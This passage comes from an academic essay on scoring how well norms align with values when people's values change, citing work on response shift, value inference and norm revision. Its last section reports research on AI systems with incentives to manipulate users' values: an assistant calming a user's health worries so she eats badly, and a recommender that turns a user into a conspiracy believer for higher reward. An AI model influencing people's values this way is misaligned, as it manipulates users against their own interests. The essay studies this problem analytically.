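Psychologists found a related problem in questionnaires that people fill in before and after a training programme. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) distinguished three kinds of change. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains them with ratings of behaviour at work. In alpha change, the behaviour itself has changed. In beta change, or recalibration, people rate the same behaviour as a 2 before the programme and a 3 afterwards because their standard has moved. In gamma change, or reconceptualisation, their understanding of what they are rating has changed. For example, "peer leadership" may mean something else to a manager after a course on leadership.

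Bedeian and colleagues propose a way to correct for recalibration. On both occasions, respondents rate how things are and how they would like them to be. The researcher fits a line that predicts the later ideal ratings from the earlier ones, and uses it to convert the earlier ratings of actual conditions to the later scale. If all the ideals moved up by one point, for example, an old 3 becomes a 4. One could equally convert the later ratings to the earlier scale. (Terborg (1982), in *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, concludes that the technique can lead to serious problems of interpretation.)

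The method would be especially risky for measuring values. It uses people's ideals to detect whether their measuring scale has moved, but their ideals may also change because their values have. If a worker comes to want more help from colleagues, the method could treat this as a stretched scale and remove a real change from the results.

Another way to deal with recalibration is to ask people to rate their past selves again. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace this method to a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they said the programme had helped. The researchers suspected that participants had become stricter judges of dogmatism, so they proposed a "then-test", in which people re-rate their earlier selves by their present standard.

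Suppose someone gives themselves a 3 for dogmatism before the programme and a 4 after it, but now says they were really a 6 before. By the new standard, they have improved by two points. But this method relies on memory, and people who expect a programme to work may remember their old selves as worse than they were.

Health researchers call these changes in standards "response shift". *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) made the idea central to the study of how patients adapt to illness. Sprangers and Schwartz also include reprioritisation, a change in how much each part of life matters. The examples below come from Vanier and colleagues. The last column and the parallel with economics are inferences, since this research concerns health and does not discuss alignment scores.

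| Kind of shift | Example | Counterpart in an alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | After the extreme pain of renal colic, a patient rates the same back pain as 3 out of 10 instead of 5 | A change in $f_v$ or $P$, which grade the states |
| Reprioritisation | After a car crash that causes permanent motor problems, relationships matter more to someone than physical functioning | A change in the weights $w_v$ |
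| Reconceptualisation | After a depressive disorder, someone counts exhaustion as part of mental health | A change in the properties $\Phi_v$ |

Reprioritisation is a weight change, while recalibration and reconceptualisation are both forms of grounding drift.

The Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, a health measure, uses the same formula as the weighted alignment score. Patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how each is going, and divide 100 points among them by importance. The index multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. A patient's score can therefore rise without any area of life going better, as B's score rose from 0.16 to 0.20. Researchers who use the schedule test separately for changes in the weights, as the split between outcomes and weights would do for norms.

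*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies that looked for response shift. Although 130 of the studies found some, they found it in only 793 of the 4,868 possible effects tested across the review, or 16.3%. Most of the effects were small. Median recalibration effects were mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and the medians for reprioritisation and reconceptualisation rarely exceeded 0.15.

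Most comparisons over time showed no shift, which may give some support to treating values as fixed. But these figures come from patients rating their own health, so they provide little evidence about how citizens' values respond to a tax.

Alignment scores have one advantage over questionnaires. A designer who has kept a record of incomes can score the society of ten years ago by today's weights without asking anyone to remember it, which makes both rows of the table easy to fill in.

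### Choosing a norm with a conditional score

The conditional reading is hard to fault as an account of what a score means, but people calculate these scores to choose norms. Sierra and colleagues end with a list of questions that their model can express, the first of which is which subset of norms has the "optimal alignment" for a group. Montes and Sierra put "optimally value-aligned" in the title of their 2022 paper. Once a government adopts the tax that scores highest, everyone has to pay it, including people who no longer hold the values used to calculate the score.

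It is partly fair to blame the user for this rather than the measure, but a tax can't be made to apply only while people's weights stay at 0.40. Choosing a norm by its score requires a further premise, that the values people held at the time of measurement are the right ones to use. Nothing in the formula supports this premise, and if it is false, a perfectly accurate score can lead to the choice of the wrong norm.

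The argument from comparability shows that a comparison should use the same values on both sides. This is a reason to stay within one row of the table, but not a reason to prefer the top row.

Economists who agree on holding tastes fixed still disagree about which tastes to use. For comparisons over time, Baqaee and Burstein use the final tastes because they consider today's preferences more relevant than past ones. Martin notes that, in principle, the tastes need not belong to either of the dates being compared.

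Holding preferences fixed can change a measurement substantially. By the usual measure, American productivity grew by 60% between 1947 and 2014. Baqaee and Burstein calculate that it would have grown by 78% if the economy had kept its 1947 industrial structure. If rising incomes and changing tastes were the only reasons the structure changed, the growth relevant to welfare, judged by final preferences, was 47%.

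Baqaee and Burstein also say that initial preferences are more convenient for looking ahead, and final preferences for looking back. In both cases, the calculation uses the preferences held at the time it is made. A designer who followed this practice would choose a norm in 2026 using that year's weights and review it in 2036 using the weights of 2036. Each calculation would hold values fixed, but the designer could approve the norm in 2026 and reject it in 2036, even if its effects were exactly as predicted.

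Using today's preferences is also harder to justify when the thing being evaluated has shaped them. In Baqaee and Burstein's main analysis, tastes change for reasons outside the model, such as ageing. But if norm A has made people care less about equality, judging A by their final weights gives it credit for changing their values, which a fixed standard was supposed to prevent. Using the initial weights avoids this but ignores anything people have learned since. The designer has to choose between them by judging whose values should count, which can't be settled mathematically.

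That judgement is sometimes unnecessary. In the table, the change in outcomes is an improvement for anyone who gives equality a weight above about 0.43, so if the weight people give equality had moved from 0.45 to 0.50, both rows would have shown an improvement. A designer can report the results under both sets of weights and claim an improvement only where both show one. This leaves some cases undecided, which seems to me better than settling them by an unexplained choice of date.

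The comparability argument also counts against group averages, which most users of these measures want to keep. If one member of a two-person group gives equality a weight of 0.40 and the other gives it 0.50, norm B scores 0.16 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so the group's score is 0.18. That average combines two scores that, according to the argument, can't be compared when they belong to one person at different dates.

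I don't see how to reject averages over time on grounds of comparability while accepting averages over people. A defender could call the group average a convention for treating people equally, without claiming that the numbers measure the same thing, but one could adopt a similar convention for the same person at different dates.

### When no common scale is left

Holding values fixed helps only if one can apply the same standard at both dates. This is easy when the weights change, and sometimes when the meaning of a value changes. For example, when the player in the prisoner's dilemma switched measures of inequality, one could still calculate both measures for every round from the record of gains.

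After a deeper change in what a value means, it can be impossible to grade earlier years by the new meaning. For example, people may now use privacy to mean that patients have a say in what happens to their information after a file is opened. A hospital that only counted opened files has no record of whether earlier patients had that say. The old measure still works for both dates, and the hospital can truthfully report that it hasn't changed, but this tells patients very little about what they now care about. Bedeian and colleagues say that such a redefinition makes a comparison of ratings before and after "virtually meaningless", unless the redefinition was the purpose of the programme.

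Updating the grounding doesn't restore the comparison, since the earlier years still lack the data, so this problem favours neither approach for measuring change over time. But it counts against the fixed measure as a guide to the present, because an updated measure of today's hospital would at least be based on what today's patients mean.

Changes of weight and changes of meaning may also be hard to separate. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative health studies, found that reconceptualisation (a change of meaning) commonly occurred together with reprioritisation (a change of weight). If values behave similarly, people who give equality more weight under norm B may also come to mean something different by it. B's score of 0.4 on equality would then be out of date along with the weight, and splitting the change into outcomes and weights would give a precise number for each part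 but misdescribe the change.

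## Updating the values and revising the norms

A designer who has to choose between the values of 2026 and the values of 2036 could avoid the choice by measuring again every year and always using the latest figures. The formula stays the same and only its inputs change. Everything in the weighted score that describes the agent's values then carries the date $t$ of the latest measurement:

$$\mathsf{Algn}_t = \frac{1}{x\,l}\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{l}\sum_{v\in V_t} w_{v,t}\, f_{v,t}\big(P_t(s_{d-1}\models\Phi_{v,t}),\;P_t(s_d\models\Phi_{v,t})\big)$$

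The value system is still fixed from one measurement to the next. Updating it shortens the time it stays fixed, perhaps from decades to a year or a month.

McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents, and Tzeng and Dignum suggest that systems could realign themselves through continual learning or participation by the people they affect. With an updated score, a designer can see which norm best serves the values people hold now, but updating doesn't make scores from different years comparable.

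### Value inference

Updating the values used in a measure requires finding out what people value. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) calls this value inference and divides it into three steps. Identification finds the values that matter for a particular decision. Estimation works out how much each person cares about each value. Aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the whole society.

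Liscio and colleagues warn that questionnaires, the obvious tool for estimating people's values, often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match what people do. Actions alone aren't enough either, because the values behind them are often implicit. They therefore want to use both people's choices and the reasons people give for them. They also want the list of values to stay open to revision, and they treat estimation as a process that must be repeated, partly because value preferences change.

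How people rank their values also depends on the decision at hand. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. A government that measured the weights people give their values during a pandemic and used them for the next ten years would be applying emergency priorities to ordinary life, even if nobody's values had changed.

Liscio and colleagues illustrate the process with a woman called Amber, who takes part in an online discussion of COVID-19 rules. A software agent detects that her estimated value system differs noticeably from the society's. The list of values may lack something she cares about, the software may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the others. The agent asks her why she did specific things, such as voting for a certain proposal, and depending on her answers, the process can return to any of the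 three steps.

This is a sensible way to catch errors, but as described it catches only errors about people who seem unusual. If the software wrongly concludes that somebody agrees with the majority, there is no discrepancy to investigate. An agent that also questioned a random sample of people would find some of these mistakes.

Aggregation can matter as much as the measurements. A method by Lera-Leri and colleagues, which *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) summarises, chooses the group's value system by making its distance from the individual ones as small as possible. For a single weight $w$ and individual weights $w_j$, this means minimising

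$$\Big(\sum_{j} |w-w_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The number $p$ represents an ethical principle. At $p=1$, which the literature calls utilitarian, the group's weight is the median of its members' weights. At $p=\infty$, the egalitarian end, it is the midpoint between the lowest and highest weights, because only the largest distance counts.

If five residents give equality weights of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.80, the median is 0.40 and the midpoint is 0.55. In the two-norm example, norm B overtakes norm A at about 0.45, so the utilitarian designer picks A and the egalitarian designer picks B. If the last resident then moves from 0.80 to 0.50, the median doesn't change, but the midpoint drops to 0.40 and the egalitarian designer has to switch to A. The same thing happens if that resident's first answer was a lie. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that a single misreport can significantly affect an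 egalitarian result.

Where people's values fall into clusters, a single consensus value system might represent nobody, so Liscio and colleagues recommend using several. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* also computes agreements for separate groups, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a value system for each group instead of averaging everyone. Grouping people would also help with updating. If the old and the young form separate groups, a designer can see whether the society's average moved because people changed their minds or because one group grew.

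Value inference updates the list $V_t$ and the weights $w_{v,t}$, but none of the three steps is specifically for updating the groundings. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) describes grounding values in a specific domain as a key requirement that researchers often overlook. For example, a town could survey its residents every month to update the list and weights but still measure privacy by the number of files opened.

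### Learning groundings and weights from behaviour

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to learn both the grounding of the values and the weights agents give them. They start with a list of already identified values and assume that everyone in the society means roughly the same thing by each one, so everyone shares one grounding and only the weights differ.

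In their small example, a driver can take either a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower highway. The values are efficiency, measured by travel time, and sustainability, measured by fuel use. Less time and less fuel are better, so the scores are negative.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, with efficiency counting double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | -1.8 | -2.0 | -5.6 |
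| Highway | -2.1 | -1.2 | -5.4 |

The driver prefers the highway because it saves so much fuel, even though it is worse on the value that counts double. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues caution that such weights depend on the units of measurement. If a larger unit halved all the fuel scores, the same weights of two and one would give the city centre -4.6 and the highway -4.8, so the driver would prefer the city centre. Someone who updates a grounding therefore can't simply keep the old weights.

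For decisions made in sequence, the model gives each step a vector of rewards with one component per value:

$$\mathbf{R}_V(s,a) = \big(R_{v_1}(s,a),\ldots,R_{v_m}(s,a)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a state and $a$ an action. The vector $\mathbf{R}_V$ serves as the grounding. An agent $j$ has a list of weights $W_j$, and its reward is the weighted sum $R_j(s,a) = W_j\cdot\mathbf{R}_V(s,a)$. The alignment of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is the sum of the rewards along it.

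The groundings come first. For each value, experts compare pairs of trajectories and state how much better one is than the other, as a number $y$ between 0 and 1. If $\mathcal{A}_v(\tau)$ is the true alignment of trajectory $\tau$ with value $v$, that number should be

$$y = \frac{e^{\mathcal{A}_v(\tau)}}{e^{\mathcal{A}_v(\tau)}+e^{\mathcal{A}_v(\tau')}}$$

Comparing the city route with the highway gives a $y$ of 0.57 for efficiency, a slight preference for the city, and 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network starts with arbitrary rewards, predicts $y$ for each pair, and adjusts the rewards to reduce its errors.

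Asking only which trajectory is better would be easier, but it wouldn't show how much better, which matters when a weighted sum trades one value against another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a perfect fit recovers the alignment of every compared trajectory up to a constant, provided a chain of comparisons connects them all. The constant doesn't affect any ranking. Experts who can't give exact numbers could rate each trajectory on a simple scale, from which the program would calculate an approximate $y$.

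The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does. The program starts with a set of weights, computes how someone with those weights would behave, and compares the result with the agent's actual behavior. If the agent takes high-fuel roads less often than predicted, the program raises the weight on sustainability, and it repeats this process until the two patterns match. The method assumes that people choose rationally according to their values and use other considerations only to break ties, so if a driver takes a slow road because she misread the map, the program will infer that she values comfort.

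### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism (following good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible even at great risk). In the second, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

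| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the simulated world | 1,200 states, 7 actions | 714 road segments |
| Compared pairs of trajectories | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Different sets of weights tested | 6 | 10 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned groundings and true weights | 98.7% to 99.5% | 100% |
| Largest error in a learned weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned groundings and learned weights | 99.2% to 99.6% | 95.0% to 99.8% |

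The firefighters' groundings were harder to learn because their rewards followed rules that depended on the situation, while the drivers' rewards were simple functions of fuel, speed and time. For the drivers, the weights were harder to learn. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 instead, but these weights led to the same routes.

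Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so many combinations of weights explain the same journeys, and the program cannot distinguish them. This does no harm when predicting routes on these roads, but it is a serious problem for tracking changes in values. The learned weight on sustainability could rise from 0 to 0.15 between two measurements even though the driver's values stayed the same. A real shift from efficiency to sustainability could also go unnoticed.

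The difference between a driver's true weights and the learned weights also matters for scoring norms, since a new norm can separate values that used to go together. A rule might improve sustainability by 0.5, lower efficiency by 0.1 and leave comfort unchanged. It would score -0.07 under the driver's true weights but 0.03 under the learned weights. The program would then recommend a rule that the driver opposes, even though it had predicted the driver's behaviour perfectly.

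The tests were also easier than real life in two ways. The simulation supplied exact comparisons, whereas people would have given rough ones. In the second stage, the program had each agent's complete policy (the probability of every action in every state) instead of a limited number of observed journeys.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method relies on each agent's values staying constant, though they don't list this among their assumptions. The program fits a single set of weights to all of an agent's observed behaviour at once. The firefighter results show what would happen if an agent's values changed halfway through. Agents who cared only about professionalism averaged 4.89 on professionalism and 2.91 on proximity, while agents who cared only about proximity averaged 4.26 and 3.51. A firefighter who spent half the observed period with each set of values would average about 4.58 and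 3.21, very close to the averages for a firefighter with equal weights. Because the program adjusts the weights until these averages match, it would assign this firefighter weights of about 0.5 each, which the firefighter never held.

Discarding old observations would reduce the problem but leave fewer to learn from. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that static datasets won't adapt as values evolve. They propose to explore active learning, in which the program selects the most informative questions to ask. They also consider letting the weights depend on context, so that a driver could put efficiency first in general but sustainability first in densely populated areas. This would prevent some false alarms, because an updater that ignored context would record a change of values whenever the driver entered a town.

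### Revising norms while a system runs

New measurements affect people only when someone changes the norms, a step that research on norm revision automates. In "Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems" (2020), Davide Dell'Anna, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz adjust the penalties for breaking norms while the system is in use. Their program learns from data how obeying or violating each norm relates to the system's objectives. It combines this with an estimate of the agents' preferences, then tries penalties that should bring the system closer to its objectives. They tested it in a traffic simulator. In later work with Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan, they revised the content of prohibitions as well as the penalties.

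This kind of revision can leave the objectives fixed. A speed limit may change every hour because traffic changes, while safety and travel time keep the relative importance the designer gave them. Revising norms is therefore compatible with a fixed value system, and it responds to changes in values only if somebody also updates the objectives.

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, a research agenda that Dell'Anna co-wrote. They observe that norm revision often responds only to effectiveness or compliance, not to whether the norms still fit people's values. In one of their examples, most passengers ignore a strict mask rule. A program that aims only at compliance would raise the fine, while one that also looked at values might propose dropping the rule after finding that passengers no longer see the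 point of it. High compliance can also be misleading, because people may comply out of fear of the penalty.

Ajmeri and colleagues describe a society as being in value-norm equilibrium when its norms and its members' values are aligned. The organisation can bring this about by revising its norms, or the members can by reflecting on their values and perhaps changing them. Ajmeri and colleagues call for measures of misalignment that would trigger either process, and for research on the tipping points at which changed values force a change of norms or norms cause a lasting change in values.

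Including both directions is right, but equilibrium is a weak test of whether the result is good. In the example where people come to favor whichever norm is adopted, either norm leads to an equilibrium. A town that starts with a weight of 0.44 on equality adopts A and drifts to 0.30, while a town that starts at 0.46 adopts B and drifts to 0.50. A difference of 0.02 in the first survey, which could easily be sampling error, therefore determines how people live and what they come to value.

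If people instead tire of whichever norm they have, measuring misalignment over time, as the agenda proposes, would at least show that the town keeps switching norms.

### Settling values by argument

The methods so far treat values as facts about people that a designer has to find out, whereas researchers in computational argumentation let people argue about values. In Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation frameworks, every argument promotes a value, and some arguments attack others. Each audience is defined by how it ranks the values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

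Suppose a town is considering street cameras. One resident argues for them because they deter burglars, which promotes security. Another argues against them because they record innocent people, which violates privacy. The two arguments attack each other, so an audience that ranks security first accepts the cameras and an audience that ranks privacy first rejects them. A third resident then shows that cameras made no difference to burglary in similar towns. This is an argument about facts, and by the usual convention every audience ranks truth highest. It therefore defeats the argument for the cameras with both audiences, and both now accept the argument against them.

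A conclusion is objectively acceptable if it holds for every audience and subjectively acceptable if it holds for at least one. An objectively acceptable conclusion still holds when the ranking of the values changes, so the town doesn't need to survey its residents again to check it unless new arguments come up.

Bench-Capon, Sylvie Doutre and Paul Dunne went further in "Audiences in argumentation frameworks" (2007), arguing that people can't say how their values rank outside a particular context, so the ranking has to result from practical reasoning and can't be an input to it. In their formal dialogues, a ranking emerges as people defend their positions. A mayor who defends the cameras against the privacy argument by putting security first is committed to that order and can't reverse it later in the same dialogue to defeat another argument. If this is right, a fixed list of weights is a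 problem even before anyone's values change, because people had no such list to begin with.

People can also dispute what a value means. In "Practical reasoning using values", Thomas van der Weide, Frank Dignum and colleagues (2010) point out that earlier approaches assume it is known whether an action promotes a value, although people often disagree about this. They define values as preference orders over states and provide patterns of argument for debating what a value means. In the hospital example, a patient could argue that privacy requires a say in what happens to the information after a file is opened. Staff could accept or contest this, and the grounding would change if the patient prevailed.

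Unlike a new survey result, argument leaves a record of why the values changed. An auditor could read the hospital's record and judge whether the patient's reasons were good. The formal framework can't make that judgement by itself because it takes the arguments and attacks as given and derives what follows from them, so a misleading claim that nobody challenges will be accepted. Large public debates also need moderators. Liscio and colleagues note that polarisation and a lack of inclusivity often make discussion on unmoderated platforms poor. They suggest that artificial agents could moderate, which would give the software some influence over the values it is supposed to identify.

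### Designs that can change later

Updating a score is easier than rebuilding what people built because of it. A town can amend a tax in its next budget, but it has to live with a motorway for generations. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel addresses this problem in "Design for value change", first published in 2018. He distinguishes five kinds of change: new values emerge, existing values become relevant to a technology, the priorities among values shift, people conceive of values differently, or people translate them into different requirements. The first two alter the list $V_t$, the third alters the weights, and the last two alter the groundings.

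He proposes three features that help a design cope with value change. Designers can change an adaptable system after people have started using it. People can use a flexible system in different ways without changing its design. A robust system keeps working acceptably when values change, even if nobody alters the design or the way they use it. A navigation app, for example, would be adaptable if the company could update its software, flexible if drivers could set their own balance between time and fuel, and robust if it recommended routes that were reasonably good on both.

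Adding a third norm to the two-norm example makes it possible to measure robustness. This norm, C, scores 0.17 on both equality and personal gain, so it scores 0.17 however the two values are weighted.

| Weight on equality | Norm A | Norm B | Norm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Largest shortfall from the best norm | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

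C does not have the highest alignment at any date, but it is the safest of the three if the weight could end up anywhere between 0.30 and 0.70 and the town can't easily change its choice. C does not protect against grounding drift, because its scores of 0.17 hold only if equality keeps its meaning.

Each feature also has a drawback. A tax that changes every year makes planning hard, and a company that can update its software to follow people's values can also update it for other reasons.

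### How often, and at what cost

Nobody has settled how often to measure. Liscio and colleagues say that defining when results are good enough to act on is a significant research challenge. Ajmeri and colleagues write that norms become irrelevant if they lag behind changes in the environment, but that people fail to coordinate if norms or values change too fast. They say few studies model how quickly norms and values should adapt together. According to Tzeng and Dignum, validating a system in the real world may take several years, during which the values it was built on can change.

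A short interval does not solve the problem, as a simple example shows. Suppose a town's average weight on equality starts at 0.40 and rises by 0.01 a year, so that norm B overtakes norm A after about five and a half years. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.20, a survey of 100 randomly chosen people has a standard error of 0.02, twice the yearly change. The difference between two such surveys has a standard error of about 0.028. Using the usual threshold of two standard errors, the town could detect the trend only after nearly six years, when A is already the wrong choice. To detect it in little more than a year, the town would have to survey 2,500 people each time.

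Averaging the last five yearly surveys reduces the noise by more than half, but the result is two years out of date on average. Every method of updating the values involves this trade-off between noise and delay, including methods that learn from behaviour. One way to run fewer surveys is to measure often only when the estimate is near the point where the ranking flips. A town at 0.20 can wait much longer for its next survey than a town at 0.43, at least while changes are gradual.

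Measuring also takes people's time. If each of the 10,000 comparisons in the firefighter simulation took an expert one minute, the experts would need about 167 hours, and they would have to repeat some of that work whenever the meaning of a value shifted. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recognise that the need for human experts limits the amount of training data.

They expect observations of behaviour to be easier to get, but collecting them can be more intrusive than a survey. To learn a driver's weights, a program needs data on where the driver goes, and it has to keep collecting that data to detect changes. A system designed to respect privacy would have to monitor people continuously to find out how much privacy they want. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that trajectories and preferences may count as sensitive data. Liscio and colleagues hold that people must consent to value inference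 and be able to dispute its results, and that modelling consent and dissent computationally is still an open challenge.

A perfect measurement, free and available every day, would leave the most serious objection untouched. An updater receives a new weight and has no information about how it came about. If people come to care less about equality, the updated score follows the change whether they thought carefully about the question, got used to inequality under norm A, or believed a misleading campaign. (More frequent retraining doesn't help, because the system's own influence is already in the new data.)

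Asking people for their reasons, as Liscio and colleagues suggest, might help distinguish some of these cases, though people often don't know what changed their minds. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to keep humans involved and to protect autonomy and pluralism, but they also propose to guide a society towards equilibrium partly by "influencing the values of its member actors". If success is measured by the gap between norms and values, an organisation can close the gap by changing either one, and people's values may be easier to change than the norms.

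## Modelling the system's influence on values

A designer can model how the norm or AI system under evaluation influences people's values, since updating the values doesn't show whether that norm or system changed them. The model predicts how each available choice would change people's values, so the designer can check whether changing them raises the score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds such a model for an AI system that assists one person.

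They begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. It's unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later instruction. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might also soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly. She would then be truly satisfied, but her earlier self might be horrified.

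### A person whose values can move

A Markov decision process, the model of step-by-step decisions that Barez and Torr also use, normally has one reward function, which says how good each step is. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process has a whole family of them:

$$M = \langle S,\;\Theta,\;A,\;T,\;\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states of the world and $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a cognitive state, meaning everything in a person that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the value that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to a move from $s$ to $s'$ through action $a$. It corresponds to the preference function in an alignment score. A change in $\theta$ can therefore be a weight change, grounding drift or a temporary bad mood.

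The transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ models the system's influence on values. It gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, both of which can depend on what the system does.

Each reward function evaluates every possible step, including those that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, someone who is sober can have firm views about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

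The formulas for alignment scores already let a designer add people's current opinions to the description of the world, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this does not settle the main question of whose opinions count. Scoring every step by the opinions held at the time is one possible answer among several, and a designer who rejects it still has to choose another.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards. A decision process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under all the reward functions the person could come to have. The two-norm example is normatively ambiguous because norm A is better aligned when the weight on equality is 0.40 and norm B is better aligned when it is 0.50.

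Judging whether a system influenced someone also requires knowing how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, $\pi_{noop}$, under which the AI always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of the person's cognitive states under that policy. Any policy that leads to a different distribution influences the person. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person. This definition also covers side effects, so an objective can create an incentive for influence even if the change in values does not raise the score.

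### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing turns him back. Each showing scores −100 under his original values, even if he is a believer when he watches it, and +100 under his altered values.

We also need a value for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues have another example, about a personal trainer, that they describe as mathematically identical. Inaction there is worth 10 by the original values and -100 by the altered ones. With those numbers, three steps give these totals:

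| What the AI does for three steps | By Bob's original values | By his altered values | Each step by the values he holds at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | -300 | 30 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | -300 | 300 | 100 |

The last column is the sum that a system maximises if it tries to please Bob at every moment. The first showing subtracts 100 because Bob is not yet a believer, and each later one adds 100 because he has become one. Over $H$ steps, influence therefore gives $100(H-2)$ and inaction gives $10H$. Inaction gives the higher sum for one or two steps, and influence gives the higher sum for any longer horizon.

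Someone might object that if Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would report a cost much larger than 100, and one that grew with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues answer that the altered Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the original Bob could raise his again, with no natural stopping point.

Maximising momentary reward can even go against what all of a person's possible selves want. In another of their examples, inaction is worth 5 and influence 0 by the original values, while inaction is worth 25 and influence 20 by the altered ones. The original and altered selves both prefer inaction by 5. Yet over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because the altered self rates both actions higher. The comparability problem is more harmful here because the system is rewarded for moving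 people to whichever values produce higher numbers.

### How far ahead the system looks

Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. Their two-reward theorem concerns a finite world without chance events, in which a person has original values $\theta_0$ and could acquire altered values $\theta_\Delta$. Only one particular action in a particular state causes the change, and it can't be undone. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the long run, with each step judged by the values held at the time. The theorem applies if, for some positive $\epsilon$,

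$$\bar r(\pi,s'_\Delta,\theta_\Delta)\;-\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi',s_0,\theta_0)\;>\;\epsilon$$

The first term is the average that some policy $\pi$ can reach from $s'_\Delta$, the state just after the change. The second is the best average that any policy in $\Pi_0$, the set of policies that never cause the change, can reach from the starting state $s_0$. If the first term is larger and the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the person's values.

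The proof works because changing someone causes a loss once, while the gain recurs at every step. However large the loss, gains of more than $\epsilon$ per step will eventually add up to more.

The condition is weak, since it only requires the person to be easier to satisfy afterwards, but the theorem makes stronger assumptions about the world. For instance, it doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he changes back when the AI leaves him alone, although the same arithmetic applies to him.

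Making a system look only a short way ahead removes some incentives but creates others. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead will use it, while one that looks further may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a recommender with a longer horizon could also learn to increase its reward by making people addicted.

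The horizon and the incentive may have no simple relation. In a constructed example, inaction earns 1 per step, while influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better choice only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

Designers can also misjudge how far ahead a system optimises. Suppose a recommender picks each video to maximise the predicted viewing time for the whole session, and its owners keep retraining it on the results of its own recommendations. It makes only one choice at a time, but under idealised conditions it converges on the same behaviour as a system that plans the whole session.

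### Eight objectives

If the horizon can't solve the problem, one has to choose which of a person's values to use to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the reward of step $t$ according to the values $\theta$, and $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ according to those values. Except for the Pareto rule, each objective is to maximise the expected value of its formula.

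| Objective | Formula | Motive | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving people to values that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores all earlier selves, so any influence that ends in approval counts as a success |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | If later values don't count, there should be nothing to gain from changing them | Can cause lock-in, or drive people away from their initial values |
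| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{noop})\,R_\theta(t)$ | People change anyway, so use the values they would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving values beyond their natural course, and can still reward influence |
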